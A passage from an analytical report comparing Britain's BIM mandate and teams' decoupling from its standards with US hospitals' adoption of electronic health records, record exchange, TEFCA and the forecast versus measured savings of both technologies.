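| Project | Client | Stage | Not implemented | Violated | Assimilated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Handover | 12 | 32 | 19 |
| 2 | A | Handover | 12 | 32 | 19 |
| 3 | A | Handover | 12 | 30 | 19 |
| 4 | A | Construction | 11 | 31 | 18 |
| 5 | A | Design | 11 | 15 | 17 |
| 6 | B | Construction | 18 | no count | 22 |
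| 8 | C | Construction | 7 | no count | 5 |

On projects 1 and 2, the three kinds of shortfall add up to 63 of the 144 clauses (44%). The study gives no count for accommodation. The teams may not have fulfilled all of the other 81 clauses, because the lists are partial and some clauses may not have come up. Project 5 was still in design, which may explain why it had only 15 violations.

The first column of counts adds up to 83 skipped clauses, and 67 of them come from PAS 1192-3, the standard for the operating phase. All seven projects also skipped a clause in PAS 1192-2 that calls for the client to define a formal handover process. So the project teams were least likely to carry out the clauses meant to get the door's details to the maintenance team.

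The clients' interests explain much of this. Organisation A wanted BIM mainly to help it put up buildings. Organisation B commissions schools that other bodies run, so it would not receive the savings from good maintenance data, and one of its managers said the organisation lacked the resources to do much with the data. Old habits also contributed. Consultants wrote the information requirements, as they would on a conventional project, and the facilities managers who would use the information joined late and requested different things.

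Organisation B chose not to make BIM a pass-or-fail test for contractors because it expected criticism if it shut out smaller firms. In an industry of such small firms, a strict test would have excluded many local builders.

Organisation B was the only one of the three that had to comply with the mandate. Organisation A adopted BIM mostly for the sake of its public reputation, and organisation C adopted it because it expected to benefit. Organisation C's project 8 had the fewest shortfalls, and organisation B's project 6 had the most skipped and assimilated clauses. The difference might mean that self-interest works better than compulsion, but practice could explain it just as well, because project 8 was organisation C's second attempt at Level 2. The comparison also covers only one project from each organisation.

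The study has other limits. Five of its eight projects belong to one client, and most of the buildings are laboratories or teaching blocks. The researchers chose the projects for variety, not to represent British construction. Their counts weight trivial and vital clauses equally and depend on judgement, especially about whether a team understood a clause's purpose. The study can show that decoupling happens, and how, but not how common it is across the country. The researchers also say they do not know whether the causes they found fully explain it.

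The projects followed the older British standards, so ISO 19650 may have helped since. The Centre for Digital Built Britain, the Cambridge centre where the lead researcher worked, described the new standards as more detailed and prescriptive, which is hard to reconcile with BSI's account that the content hardly changed.

### Other countries, with and without a mandate

Wales is a useful comparison because its devolved government never introduced its own BIM mandate. Rawdin, Khudhair and Li (2026), in *BIM and ISO 19650 Implementation in the Welsh Construction Industry*, surveyed 23 contractors and 19 local authority staff. Of these respondents, 88% used BIM, but only 29% implemented ISO 19650 or the PAS 1192 standards. About half the contractors implemented one of them, while none of the local authority staff reported doing so.

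The researchers also drew on workshops held between 2017 and 2023 and on four interviews with contractors' digital staff. One contractor described the EIRs it received as "copied from old projects or so generic they're useless". An interviewee said that their firm wrote the client's EIR about half the time, and that the client then signed it without really understanding it. Much the same complaints arose on organisation A's and B's projects.

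Rawdin and colleagues conclude that templates, training and clear responsibilities matter more than a mandate. Their participants agreed, and one told them, "We don't need a mandate - we need a map." The evidence does not quite support that conclusion, because the survey is small, the researchers warn against using it as a benchmark, and there was no matching survey in England. Welsh contractors may also have learned BIM because of the English rule, since many of them could bid for work in England. The study does establish that people can widely adopt BIM software without a mandate at home and still not follow the standards.

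Hong Kong requires BIM on all public projects. *A Critical Examination of BIM Policy Mandates*, an analysis of Hong Kong's policy documents, found that organisations' responses ranged from training staff and running pilot projects to making no attempt to adopt BIM. It warns that the mandate could create a two-tier industry, in which firms ready for BIM take the public work. Organisation B was trying to avoid this outcome.

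The United States has a voluntary national BIM standard but no single national mandate. According to Rawdin and colleagues, BIM spread there mostly through large private clients and federal agencies such as the General Services Administration, which manages government buildings. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed COBie in 2007 for its own building projects. Such an agency keeps its buildings for decades, so it has a reason to pay for good handover data and check it. The British working group borrowed heavily from the American programme, but many British public clients were more like organisation B.

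Other governments have tried narrower rules. Singapore has required BIM since 2015 for certain submissions to its building regulator, so somebody has to open the model at a fixed point in those projects. Finland's national requirements grew out of work by Senate Properties, the state's property company. Germany began with pilot projects before moving towards requirements for federal infrastructure. The available comparisons mostly describe policy, so they don't show which approach worked best.

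Pressure to adopt BIM may come from outside BIM policy. Based on 41 interviews in 11 European countries, Burgess and colleagues expect wider adoption to come from investors who want green certificates for their buildings, and from EU limits on buildings' lifetime emissions, which will apply from 2030 and require BIM calculations. Four northern European countries already have similar limits. If they are right, a regulator or an investor would need the data, and a project that left it out could not get its permit or certificate.

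### Were proprietary file formats to blame?

Much of the industry blames software vendors. BIM programs save models in their own formats, and a model usually loses some information when it moves into a rival's program. Autodesk had a large enough share of the British market to benefit from this. In NBS's *Top takeaways from this year's report* (2017), 66% of respondents used an Autodesk product, and 41% used Revit, its BIM program.

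Autodesk gives a different account. Adams says the company founded the organisation that became buildingSMART, and that its staff sat on the committees behind COBie. Revit can export both IFC and COBie, and Autodesk provides a free tool that checks whether a COBie file meets British requirements. This account comes from a vendor promoting its products, and being able to export a file does not guarantee that another program will read it properly. On project 5 in the decoupling study, an engineer complained that the building model could not simply go into the thermal modelling software.

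COBie is the best evidence on whether proprietary formats were the main obstacle. If they were, COBie should have spread more easily than the alternatives, because no vendor owns it and the most popular program could export it for free. Yet in the 2023 NBS survey, 36% of respondents exchanged information in COBie, compared with 56% in IFC. When NBS asked about COBie in 2017, respondents cited a lack of client demand and the time and expertise needed to produce it.

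Many of the clauses that teams skipped in the decoupling study also had nothing to do with file formats. A client does not need any particular software to write down which information it wants or who will keep it up to date. Proprietary formats probably do more harm during design, when architects and engineers exchange detailed models, though two firms that both use Revit can swap Revit files. Comparing teams that share one vendor's software with teams that don't would help settle how much formats matter.

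### What the mandate achieved

The mandate probably sped up the adoption of BIM software. Reported use in the NBS surveys rose from 13% to 54% between the announcement and the deadline. The next year's rise of eight percentage points was the largest since 2014. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, as software improved and large contractors saw advantages in it. The Welsh figures suggest underlying demand was strong. But a firm deciding in 2012 whether to train its staff knew that its largest potential client would require BIM in four years, and this very likely made some difference.

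In 2017, over 90% of BIM users said that it had required changes to their workflow, practices and procedures, but only 4% wished they hadn't adopted it. The share of respondents who felt confident in their BIM skills rose from 35% in 2012 to 55% in 2017. However, in 2018 only 41% of respondents thought the mandate itself had been successful.

The government also got a standard written, a stage at which such efforts often stall. Within about three years of the strategy, Britain had published procedures for construction and operation, and within eight they were the basis of an international standard, ISO 19650. Ireland's public bodies now have a BIM mandate too, and the first proposed revisions of ISO 19650 are out for international consultation, according to Irish Construction News' *Irish BIM Mandate*. A contractor that learns the method in Britain can use it abroad, so the training is useful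 on more jobs.

Product data has also improved. In the 2025 NBS survey, 73% of manufacturers offered digital objects for at least some of their products, up from 56% in 2023. The increase came long after the deadline, and commercial pressure may explain more of it than the mandate does. But an architect is now more likely to find a digital version of a door with the fire rating already filled in by its manufacturer.

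## Why did US hospitals adopt electronic records years before they could exchange them?

While the British government spread BIM by requiring it on its own projects, the United States spread electronic health records (EHRs) mainly by paying hospitals and doctors to adopt them. It did this under the HITECH Act of 2009 (Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health). By 2018 nearly every hospital had an EHR, but fewer than half could exchange records with outside providers and load what they received without retyping it. A hospital can install an EHR by itself, but exchange also depends on the other hospitals, clinics and nursing homes that treat its patients, and on the companies that sell them software.

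### What HITECH paid for

To collect the money, a hospital or doctor had to use a government-certified EHR and meet objectives known as "meaningful use". Certification changed what developers sold, and the payments gave providers a reason to buy it, according to *Vendor of choice and the effectiveness of policies to promote health information*. Providers that did not take part later faced penalties. The government also created 62 regional centres to help with the change, at a cost of $657 million. Altogether it invested more than $20 billion in EHR adoption, according to *Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption*, a literature review.

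Some HITECH money went to exchange from the start, through a programme for state-level networks. But exchanging clinical summaries when patients moved between providers became a core objective only in the second stage of meaningful use, and even then a summary could count whether or not the recipient's records were updated. If a hospital changed a patient's dose of blood thinner and sent her home, it could count the summary it sent to her family doctor even if the new dose never reached the doctor's medication list. HITECH mostly rewarded things that each provider could do without much help from others, and those things came first.

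### Two curves

Charts of EHR adoption often start at 9% of hospitals in 2008 and reach 98% in 2018. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements*, by Patel, Richwine and colleagues (2026) at the federal health IT office (ONC), labels the whole line as adoption of a certified EHR, which is misleading because the government had not certified any products in 2008. The figures up to 2018 count hospitals with a "basic EHR", one that can record patient information, take orders and show test results, according to ONC's *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026). By 2012, a year after certification began, 91% of hospitals had a certified product, but only 44% had a basic EHR. Many had evidently bought the software before they were using all of its main functions.

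In 2008, most hospitals already kept some records electronically, though only 7% had fully electronic records and another 69% had partly electronic ones. According to *Pre-pandemic assessment*, average adoption of individual EHR functions rose from 36% in 2009 to 91% in 2019. Doctors' notes and electronic ordering of medications and consultations were among the functions that spread fastest, from below 20% to around 90%.

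Even so, hospitals adopted EHRs very quickly once the payments were available. The share with a basic EHR rose from 16% in 2010 to 76% in 2014. Software was also improving, so the payments may not explain the whole increase, but the timing is consistent with their having worked. ONC describes its brief *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024* as its final formal report on the subject.

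Exchange is harder to measure than adoption. Since 2014, ONC and the American Hospital Association have asked hospitals whether they *send* patient summaries to outside providers, *receive* summaries from them, *find* records by searching outside sources, and *integrate* what arrives, meaning the EHR takes it in without anyone typing it. The table gives the percentages from ONC's *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026).

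| Share of hospitals that | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 78% | 88% | 89% | 91% | 92% | 96% |
| Receive | 56% | 72% | 78% | 85% | 87% | 93% |
| Find | 48% | 55% | 65% | 80% | 84% | 94% |
| Integrate | 40% | 41% | 62% | 74% | 78% | 79% |
| Do all four | 23% | 29% | 46% | 62% | 70% | 76% |

In 2014, nearly twice as many hospitals sent summaries as could integrate them, which fits what the meaningful use program had rewarded. Integration is still the least common of the four activities, and its rate has been flat since 2022. The last row counts only hospitals that integrate, so it can't rise above 79% until more of them do.

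The 2023 figure of 70% includes hospitals that exchange only sometimes. In *Interoperable Exchange of Patient Health Information Among U.S. Hospitals*, Gabriel, Richwine and colleagues (2024) found that 43% did all four routinely and 27% did so sometimes. The routine share was 53% among hospitals that belonged to a larger system and 22% among independent hospitals. While 42% of hospitals sent summaries to most or all of the outside hospitals they dealt with, only 17% did so for nursing homes and other long-term care, and 16% for mental health and addiction services.

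Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, usually through the head of IT, and only 50 to 60% of hospitals respond to the recent surveys. Researchers weight the answers to correct for nonresponse, but nobody checks whether a hospital that reports integrating outside data does it well.

### Would better incentives have been enough?

Hospitals may have lacked a financial reason to share records. A hospital paid for each scan can lose money when a doctor sees a recent scan from elsewhere and cancels a repeat. Congress hoped that new payment models, which reward providers for cutting costs or coordinating care, would change this. In 2015 it also set a national goal of widespread exchange by the end of 2018.

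Holmgren, Everson and Adler-Milstein followed 3,928 hospitals from 2014 to 2018 in *Association of Hospital Interoperable Data Sharing With Alternative Payment Model Participation* (2022). The share that did all four data-sharing activities rose from 22.6% to 45.4%, so the country missed its goal by a wide margin.

The share of hospitals doing all four rose from 33.5% to 55.4% among those in the new payment models, and from 17.6% to 37.2% among the others. Hospitals in the payment models were already ahead at the start, perhaps because better organised hospitals were more likely to join. The researchers therefore analysed changes within each hospital over time, which removes fixed differences between hospitals. They estimated that joining a payment model raised a hospital's chance of doing all four by one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from minus one to plus three. They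 also found no significant effect for any of the three kinds of payment model separately: groups of providers that share savings, primary care practices that coordinate a patient's care, and single payments for a whole episode of treatment.

The study makes it unlikely that these programmes had a large effect on exchange, but it does not show that financial incentives can't work. Most of the programmes offered a share of any savings without a penalty for overspending, and the researchers suggest that this incentive was too weak or that hospitals found easier ways to save. Even a hospital with a strong incentive may have nobody to exchange records with.

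The barriers reported in the same study support this last explanation. Among hospitals that did all four activities in 2018, only 3% said they lacked the technical ability to send records. But 66% said some partners had an EHR that could not receive them, 48% said some had no suitable system, and 55% had trouble finding recipients' electronic addresses. HITECH had done little for many of these partners. Nursing homes, for instance, could not claim its main payments.

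*US Hospital Engagement in Core Domains of Interoperability* (2016) did not find that hospitals exchanged more in 2014 where more of their neighbours were equipped for it, as we would expect if partners mattered most. Neither the share of local hospitals that sent records electronically nor the number of local doctors who had reached the second stage of meaningful use predicted whether a hospital engaged in all four domains of interoperability. These measures are crude, since a hospital cares about the few providers who share its patients, and only 21% of hospitals engaged in all four domains at that time. Still, the result suggests that exchange may not depend simply on how many local providers are equipped for it.

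### Rival vendors, patient matching and information blocking

Hospitals complained most about exchanging data with users of other vendors' software. In 2018, 81% of the hospitals that did all four activities found this harder than exchanging data with users of their own vendor's software.

Doctors also find outside information easier to use when it comes from a practice with the same EHR vendor. *Health interoperability across phenotypes of family physician practices* (Everson and Strawley, 2025) reports answers from 6,175 family physicians. 38% found information from the same vendor's system very easy to use, compared with 7% for information from a different vendor's system, which a third said was not at all easy to use. The same doctors answered both questions, so the gap can't simply reflect differences between well-run and badly run practices.

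It is less clear how much of the gap comes from lock-in. Vendors gain customers if their product exchanges data best with other copies of itself, but they also store the same facts in different ways, and translating between them takes work. Sharing a vendor doesn't always help. According to *Perspectives on Challenges and Opportunities for Interoperability*, a set of interviews in Ohio, some primary care doctors had trouble exchanging data with hospitals in their own health system that used the same vendor, because some vendors cannot link two separate installations of one product.

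A system that receives a record also has to identify the patient. The United States has no national patient number, so software compares details such as names, birth dates and addresses. If the software treats two people as one, a doctor may see somebody else's allergies. If it fails to link two records for the same person, the doctor may never learn that the second one exists.

In *Interoperability among U.S. Non-federal Acute Care Hospitals in 2015*, Patel, Henry and colleagues (2016) found that 33% of hospitals reported difficulty matching patients, up from 24% a year earlier, the biggest increase for any barrier. This was partly a side effect of progress, because hospitals have no trouble matching outside records until they start to receive them. In the 2018 data, hospitals in the new payment models exchanged more than other hospitals and also reported matching problems more often (54%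 against 37%). Rising complaints are therefore not good evidence that exchange is getting worse.

*Information blocking* is the legal term for practices by providers, software developers or exchange networks that interfere with accessing or exchanging electronic health information. The motive is lock-in, and HITECH paid for EHRs without forbidding such practices.

Researchers have not established how much of the delay information blocking caused. In the 2018 data, 73% of the hospitals that did all four activities said some providers who treated the same patients did not usually exchange data with them. Some of those providers may have refused, but others may have lacked the software or thought exchange wasn't worth the trouble. Complaints to the government are not much better evidence, since they are accusations from one side.

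### What changed after 2016

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 dealt more directly with the obstacles to exchanging records between organisations. It prohibited information blocking and called for the common agreement that became TEFCA, the government-backed network of networks. Rules under the act required developers of certified EHRs to supply standard interfaces based on FHIR.

These measures took years to reach hospitals. Developers had until the end of 2022 to supply the FHIR interfaces, and by then 70% of hospitals already did all four activities, so the interfaces can explain little of the rise in exchange. The share of hospitals that integrate has not risen since, even though FHIR's small units are easier to load than long documents. FHIR may have helped more with other uses, such as the apps patients use to see their own records.

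Enforcement came even later. The rules on information blocking took effect in April 2021. Developers and exchange networks have been subject to fines of up to $1 million per violation since September 2023, and providers have risked losing some of their Medicare payments since July 2024. But according to *The Wait Is Over*, a law firm's briefing (Pitman and Franco, 2026), the government did not enforce the rules until HHS, the federal health department, ordered a crackdown in September 2025. By February 2026 people had submitted nearly 1,600 complaints. That month the health IT office, then called ASTP/ONC, announced its first oversight actions, which were notices asking certain software developers to explain possible breaches.

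Congress had therefore prohibited the practice almost ten years before anyone faced enforcement. The threat of fines may have changed some behaviour earlier, but enforcement cannot explain the growth in exchange up to 2025. The government is also loosening its other main control over vendors, certification. In December 2025 it proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven more, saying that many were redundant or out of date.

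The timing fits the growth of networks better. When a hospital in a network needs a patient's records, its EHR sends out a search, and other members' systems look for a match and return what they hold. Some networks connect one vendor's customers, some cover a state or region, and others, such as Carequality and the CommonWell Health Alliance, are national. Between 2018 and 2025, the share of hospitals that sent records through a national network rose from 35% to 75%, according to Patel and colleagues. The share that used a vendor's network rose from 43% to 62%, and the share that used a regional exchange from 59% to 78%. HealthLeaders reports that hospital membership of CommonWell and Carequality grew significantly between 2018 and 2021, when the share of hospitals doing all four activities rose from 46% to 62%.

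Networks can cut the number of links each hospital needs, much as a common standard does. In Holmgren and colleagues' model, hospitals that belonged to a regional exchange were 12 percentage points more likely to do all four activities. Membership may not have caused the difference, since a hospital might join because it had already decided to exchange more. The hospitals interviewed in Ohio gave more credit to their EHR vendors. They found the regional exchanges useful for sharing documents, but not for getting the contents into another EHR.

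The most important vendor is Epic, which supplies nearly half of American hospitals. Its customers have many potential exchange partners on the same software, so Epic has solved part of the coordination problem for them. Its network, Epic Nexus, was also one of the first five that the government approved to run TEFCA, in December 2023 (Black Book, *The Last Mile of Interoperability Is Still Manual for Behavioral Health*).

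How well exchange works depends partly on the vendor. In *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, Everson, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found that Epic users' odds of getting easy-to-use outside medication data were 1.6 times those of users of athenahealth, a smaller rival. Users of three other vendors did much worse than athenahealth's. But the choice of vendor made no significant difference for notes from independent practices, which mostly use products other than Epic. Epic seems to help most where the data come from other Epic users, which gives a practice a reason to switch to Epic and makes it harder to leave later.

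### What a billion records means

TEFCA's members had exchanged about 10 million records by January 2025 and nearly 500 million by February 2026, according to ASTP/ONC's *TEFCA™, America’s National Interoperability Network, Reaches Nearly 500 Million Health Records Exchanged* (2026). By mid-2026, HHS put the total at more than 1 billion. HHS said the growth from 10 million had taken less than a year, but by the dates it had published earlier, it took more than a year.

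A billion records is about three for each American. HHS published the total without saying how many records were for treatment rather than other permitted purposes, such as payment, or how many were repeats. If a patient visits an emergency department four times and the hospital fetches the same summary each time, that could count as four records. The total also does not show whether the records contained useful information, whether an EHR could integrate them, or whether a doctor opened them.

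Some of the traffic probably moved from older networks. In a 2025 survey, 43% of hospitals took part in TEFCA and another 37% planned to, according to ONC's *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals’ Awareness of and Plans to Participate* (2026). Judging from the survey's figures, nearly nine in ten participants also belonged to a national network. Among hospitals that belonged to no national or regional network, only 10% took part in TEFCA, and more than half had not heard of it. Only 25% of independent hospitals took part, compared with 51% of hospitals in larger systems. So far TEFCA has mostly attracted hospitals that were already connected, though it may still help them by replacing several agreements with one.

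Easier access has also brought complaints of misuse. In January 2026 more than 75 health systems wrote to federal officials about "bad actors" obtaining patients' records through national networks, including TEFCA and Carequality. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS announces new oversight measures for TEFCA, touts 1B health records exchanged* describes the wider concern that companies claim to be treating patients in order to obtain and profit from their records. The networks rely largely on members to vouch for their own purposes. The health systems argued that this was not enough and asked for central oversight.

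These complaints do not show how common the abuse is, and large health systems have commercial reasons to want more control over who can request their records. But HHS took the issue seriously enough to order extra reviews of the networks and hire a contractor to audit TEFCA for up to five years, at a cost of up to $5.62 million.

TEFCA is useful because it lets hospitals exchange records with organisations they have never dealt with, but this also means they must rely on the network to have checked those organisations. When two hospitals sign their own agreement, each can find out who the other is. Under a common agreement, a hospital that refuses a suspicious request may face an information-blocking complaint if its suspicion was wrong, while answering the request may hand a patient's history to a company that wants to sell it. A common agreement only reduces this problem if its members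 trust the network's checks.

### What reaches the doctor

Most US hospitals can exchange records, but doctors' accounts of what happens in practice are much less encouraging.

Everson and colleagues used a survey that family physicians have to complete to keep their certification, so everyone who received it responded. About half of the 8,122 respondents answered questions about medications. Only 32% said their EHR often obtained medication data from outside organisations automatically. For 21%, the data often arrived automatically and were easy to find, and for 13% they were also easy to reconcile with the practice's own list. Only this last group would be confident of spotting the new dose of blood thinner without extra work.

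The figures were about as low for other kinds of data. 8% of doctors often had all of these things for test results from hospitals, and 19% did for documents about a patient's visits elsewhere. "Often" is a demanding standard, and many doctors answered "sometimes". Counting those answers raises the figure for medications to about 45%. Family physicians also rely on outside records more than most doctors do, so the figures might be better in other specialties. Still, seven in eight family physicians do not often get a usable list of medications, so it is hard to call exchange routine.

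The researchers also simulated what would happen if another 20% of doctors began to receive medication data automatically and nothing else changed. The share with a fully usable list would rise by only one percentage point, because most of the doctors who gained the data would still struggle to find it or reconcile it. If they found and reconciled it as easily as the doctors who already receive it, the gain would be about eight points. As with project teams in construction, the benefit depends on every link working, but here the links are steps inside one doctor's software.

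Hospitals report a similar gap between access and use. In 2023, 71% said that their clinicians routinely had the outside information they needed, but only 42% said that clinicians often used it, up from 18% in 2015. The hospitals whose clinicians rarely or never used outside information in 2015 mostly said that it did not appear on the screens where clinicians worked or was difficult to integrate. Only 11% of them said that clinicians did not trust it. Volume is also a problem. In Everson and Strawley's survey, 42 to 50% of doctors, depending on the type of practice, commonly received outside records full of low-value information.

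Clinicians were only slightly more satisfied with record exchange in 2024 than in 2018. In surveys by the research firm KLAS, reported by TechTarget, the share who said their EHR's integration with outside organisations met their expectations rose from 45% to 49%. Expectations may have risen as exchange became more common, which would hide some of the improvement.

Hospitals' own reports show that barriers to exchanging records are slowly becoming less severe, but not less common. In 2023 and 2025 hospitals rated seven problems, including patient matching, partners that could not receive data, and differences between vendors. On average across the seven, the share of hospitals that called a problem major fell from 30% to 21%, while the share that called it minor rose from 43% to 55%. About three in four hospitals, on average, still had each problem in 2025.

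Most hospitals still exchange some patient information by mail or fax. The share sending some this way was 71% in 2018 and 73% in 2025, even after national networks had spread and TEFCA had launched. The share receiving some this way rose from 76% to 80%. These figures do not measure volume, so hospitals may be sending fewer pages than before, but few have been able to give up mail and fax entirely.

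Hospitals' least equipped partners are probably a large part of the reason. Only 19% of mental health and addiction treatment facilities took part in a health information exchange in 2024, and 67% were unfamiliar with such exchanges or did not know whether one covered their area, according to HIT Consultant (2026). Small vendors hold more than half of the market for these facilities' software, and Epic holds under 7%. A hospital with an excellent EHR may therefore still have to fax records when it discharges a patient to one of these facilities.

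## Did the promised savings arrive?

The sponsors of EHRs and BIM justified them with forecasts of savings, and enough time has passed to check those forecasts. Researchers have measured much smaller savings than promised, and in some hospitals costs went up. Many of the best-known figures come from models that assume nearly everyone adopts the technology and uses it well, rather than from measurements.

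### RAND's $81 billion

The best-known forecast of savings in health care came from the research institute RAND in 2005. Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues estimated in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* that electronic health records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year, a little under 5% of its health spending at the time.

The researchers searched the literature for savings that individual hospitals and practices had reported from their EHRs. They scaled these savings up to the whole country and simulated what would happen as more providers bought EHRs between 2004 and 2018. They assumed that the systems would be interoperable and that 90% of providers would have one by 2018, compared with 20 to 25% of hospitals and 15 to 20% of doctors' offices at the time of the study.

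At 90% adoption, the simulated efficiency savings came to $77.4 billion a year, including $34.7 billion from shorter hospital stays and $13.7 billion from nurses' time. Preventing harm from medication errors added about $4.5 billion. Adoption would cost hospitals and doctors about $7.6 billion a year on average. Over the 15 years, the net savings came to $371 billion for hospitals and $142 billion for doctors' practices. The two add up to $513 billion, but the paper's subtitle presents them as a range, "$142–$371 billion", which later writers have repeated.

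When a study found that an EHR had saved nothing or had raised costs, the researchers attributed this to poor implementation. They also assumed that a well-designed computer system for ordering drugs would not increase medication errors, although one study had found that such a system did. They did not regard their estimate as a best case, because it left out some possible savings, such as those in long-term care. But the estimate describes hospitals that use EHRs well, and a national programme also has to work in hospitals that use them badly.

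Hillestad and colleagues wrote that their figures were "potential" savings, not predictions. The Commonwealth Fund (2005), a health care foundation, dropped that caution in September 2005, when it reported that widespread health IT "would slice $162 billion a year" from the national bill. That figure includes savings from preventing and managing disease. The RAND study's five corporate sponsors included Cerner, which sold EHRs.

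### RAND's second look

Eight years later, two other RAND researchers, Kellermann and Jones (2013), revisited the forecast in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*. They found that the quality and efficiency of care had improved only marginally, if at all, while annual health spending had grown from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion. The growth in spending is weak evidence against the forecast, because savings of $81 billion would be only 3% of $2.8 trillion, and an ageing population or expensive new drugs could easily have hidden them.

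Their better evidence was that the forecast's conditions had not been met. By their count, only 27% of hospitals and 40% of doctors used even a basic EHR. Most systems could not exchange data with other vendors' systems, so they worked more like frequent-flier cards, which tie customers to one airline, than like bank cards, which any cash machine accepts. Doctors found the software hard to use, perhaps because they were not the vendors' main customers. Insurers still mostly paid for each service, which gave providers little reason to cut services. In RAND's 2013 press release *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health*, Kellermann also blamed providers for not changing their processes.

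Kellermann and Jones concluded that the 2005 analysis was sound and that the savings should arrive once its conditions were met. This makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can attribute any shortfall to providers not yet using EHRs effectively.

A fairer date for the test is 2018, the last year of the simulation. By then hospitals had met the adoption condition but not the interoperability one. Poor exchange still cannot explain most of the shortfall, because shorter stays and saved nursing time made up 63% of the forecast efficiency savings, and a hospital can pursue both with its own EHR, whatever other hospitals do.

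The more likely explanation is that hospitals did not change how they worked, or made changes that did not save money. Hillestad and colleagues had warned that the savings would need new processes and, in some cases, cuts in resources. A hospital that discharges patients a day earlier saves little until it closes beds, cuts staff hours or treats more patients with the same staff. Hillestad and colleagues also pointed out that providers pay for EHRs while most of the savings go to Medicare and private insurers, so a hospital may have little reason to make these changes.

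### What happened to hospitals' costs

*The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman and colleagues, 2014) used data on thousands of American hospitals from 1996 to 2009 to compare spending before and after EHR adoption with spending at similar hospitals over the same period. On average, adopting an EHR was associated with a slight rise in operating costs.

The average combined very different results. Costs rose at first almost everywhere. In areas with a lot of IT activity, they fell below their starting level after about three years, but in other areas they were still above it after six. A hospital that installs an EHR needs people who can connect it to the laboratory's system, adapt its order forms and train the nurses. Such people are easier to hire in Boston than in a small farming town. Hospitals in IT-intensive areas may differ in other ways, such as having better management, so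 local skills may not explain the whole gap.

Agha (2014), in *The Effects of Health Information Technology on the Costs and Quality of Medical Care*, found no savings from health IT, even five years after adoption. The study covered 2.5 million Medicare admissions to about 3,900 hospitals between 1998 and 2005 and used differences in when hospitals adopted the technology. Adoption was associated with a 1.3% rise in the amounts hospitals billed, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Death rates, readmissions and harm from drugs hardly changed.

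Both studies end before HITECH began paying hospitals to adopt EHRs. Early adopters had no subsidy, so they were probably more eager and better prepared than the hospitals that followed. Later adopters, however, bought better software.

More recent reviews are somewhat more favourable. In *The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers*, Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen (2021) conclude that health IT improves patients' outcomes and lowers costs, but that the effects so far are modest, slow to appear and very uneven. They also found that, as in other industries, the gains depend heavily on management and skills. Their blog post about the review, which covered 975 papers, described the average effects as "major", but the paper's more cautious wording fits the cost studies better. The National Academy of Medicine was more critical in *Information Technology Interoperability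 and Use for Better Care and Evidence*, concluding that many detailed studies had shown value in particular uses of health IT but none had shown a favourable effect across the industry.

### What record exchange saved

Exchanging health information electronically was supposed to save money by sparing patients repeat scans and unnecessary hospital stays. *Reducing Medicare Spending Through Electronic Health Information Exchange* (Adjerid, Adler-Milstein and Angst, 2018) compared Medicare spending in areas with and without a regional exchange between 2003 and 2009. Annual spending per person on Medicare was $139 (1.4%) lower in areas with an exchange, after adjusting for differences such as hospital quality and patients' characteristics.

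From this, the researchers calculated that a national network could save Medicare $3.1 billion a year, according to HealthExec's *Nationwide HIE could reduce Medicare spending by 3.1B annually*. Their estimate extends the measured 1.4% to the remaining areas, assuming they would respond in the same way. Hillestad and colleagues attributed about $23 billion of their projected annual savings to Medicare, but that figure covered all potential savings from EHRs, not just those from exchange.

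A later study, *Electronic connectivity between hospital pairs* (Adler-Milstein, Linden and colleagues, 2023), used 2018 Medicare claims to find people over 65 who visited an emergency department soon after an earlier emergency visit or hospital stay. The researchers then checked whether the two hospitals belonged to the same exchange network. This is more precise than checking whether each hospital belongs to any network, because hospitals in different networks may have no connection to each other.

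Connected hospitals repeated about as many scans as unconnected ones, which suggests that exchanging records did not prevent this kind of waste. When the two hospitals a patient visited were connected, patients whom the first had treated and sent home were 1.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted on their second visit, but patients who had just been discharged from a hospital stay were 2.8 points more likely to be admitted. The increase doesn't have to mean worse care, since a doctor who can read the notes from a recent stay might sometimes find a good reason to admit the patient. But the two admission results together give no reason to expect large savings.

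Patients who returned to the same hospital had fewer repeat scans and admissions than patients who went elsewhere, even to a connected hospital. Seeing the complete record may explain this, but so might the hospital's familiarity with the patient or its incentives. The study also measured whether hospitals were connected, not whether a doctor opened the record, so a connection may often not have changed what the doctor knew.

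### The cost of poor building data

The figure that advocates of shared standards in construction cite most is $15.8 billion a year. In *Cost Analysis of Inadequate Interoperability in the U.S. Capital Facilities Industry*, written for NIST, the US standards agency, Gallaher, O'Connor and colleagues (2004) estimated that poor interoperability in large commercial, institutional and industrial buildings cost that much in 2002.

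The researchers imagined an industry in which each piece of information was entered once and immediately available to everyone, then asked firms how much they spent because the real industry fell short of this. The costs included running duplicate software to avoid problems, retyping data or searching paper archives, and delays. The researchers used the answers to estimate an average cost per square foot, which they multiplied by the floor space built in 2002 (about 1.1 billion square feet) or already standing (nearly 37 billion).

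The table gives the results, with the shares calculated by Chapman (2005), a NIST economist.

| Group | Organisations taking part | Estimated cost | Cost as a share of annual receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architects and engineers | 19 | $1.2 billion | 1.1% |
| General contractors | 9 | $1.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Specialist fabricators and suppliers | 5 | $2.2 billion | 1.2% |
| Owners and operators | 28 | $10.6 billion | 2.8% (of the value of new construction) |

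The $2.2 billion estimate for fabricators and suppliers is therefore based on five firms. The researchers recruited participants partly through trade associations and conferences, which probably attracted people who already thought interoperability was a problem. They considered the total conservative because it left out some costs, including missed opportunities and tenants' losses. The recruitment bias would raise the total and the omissions would lower it, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

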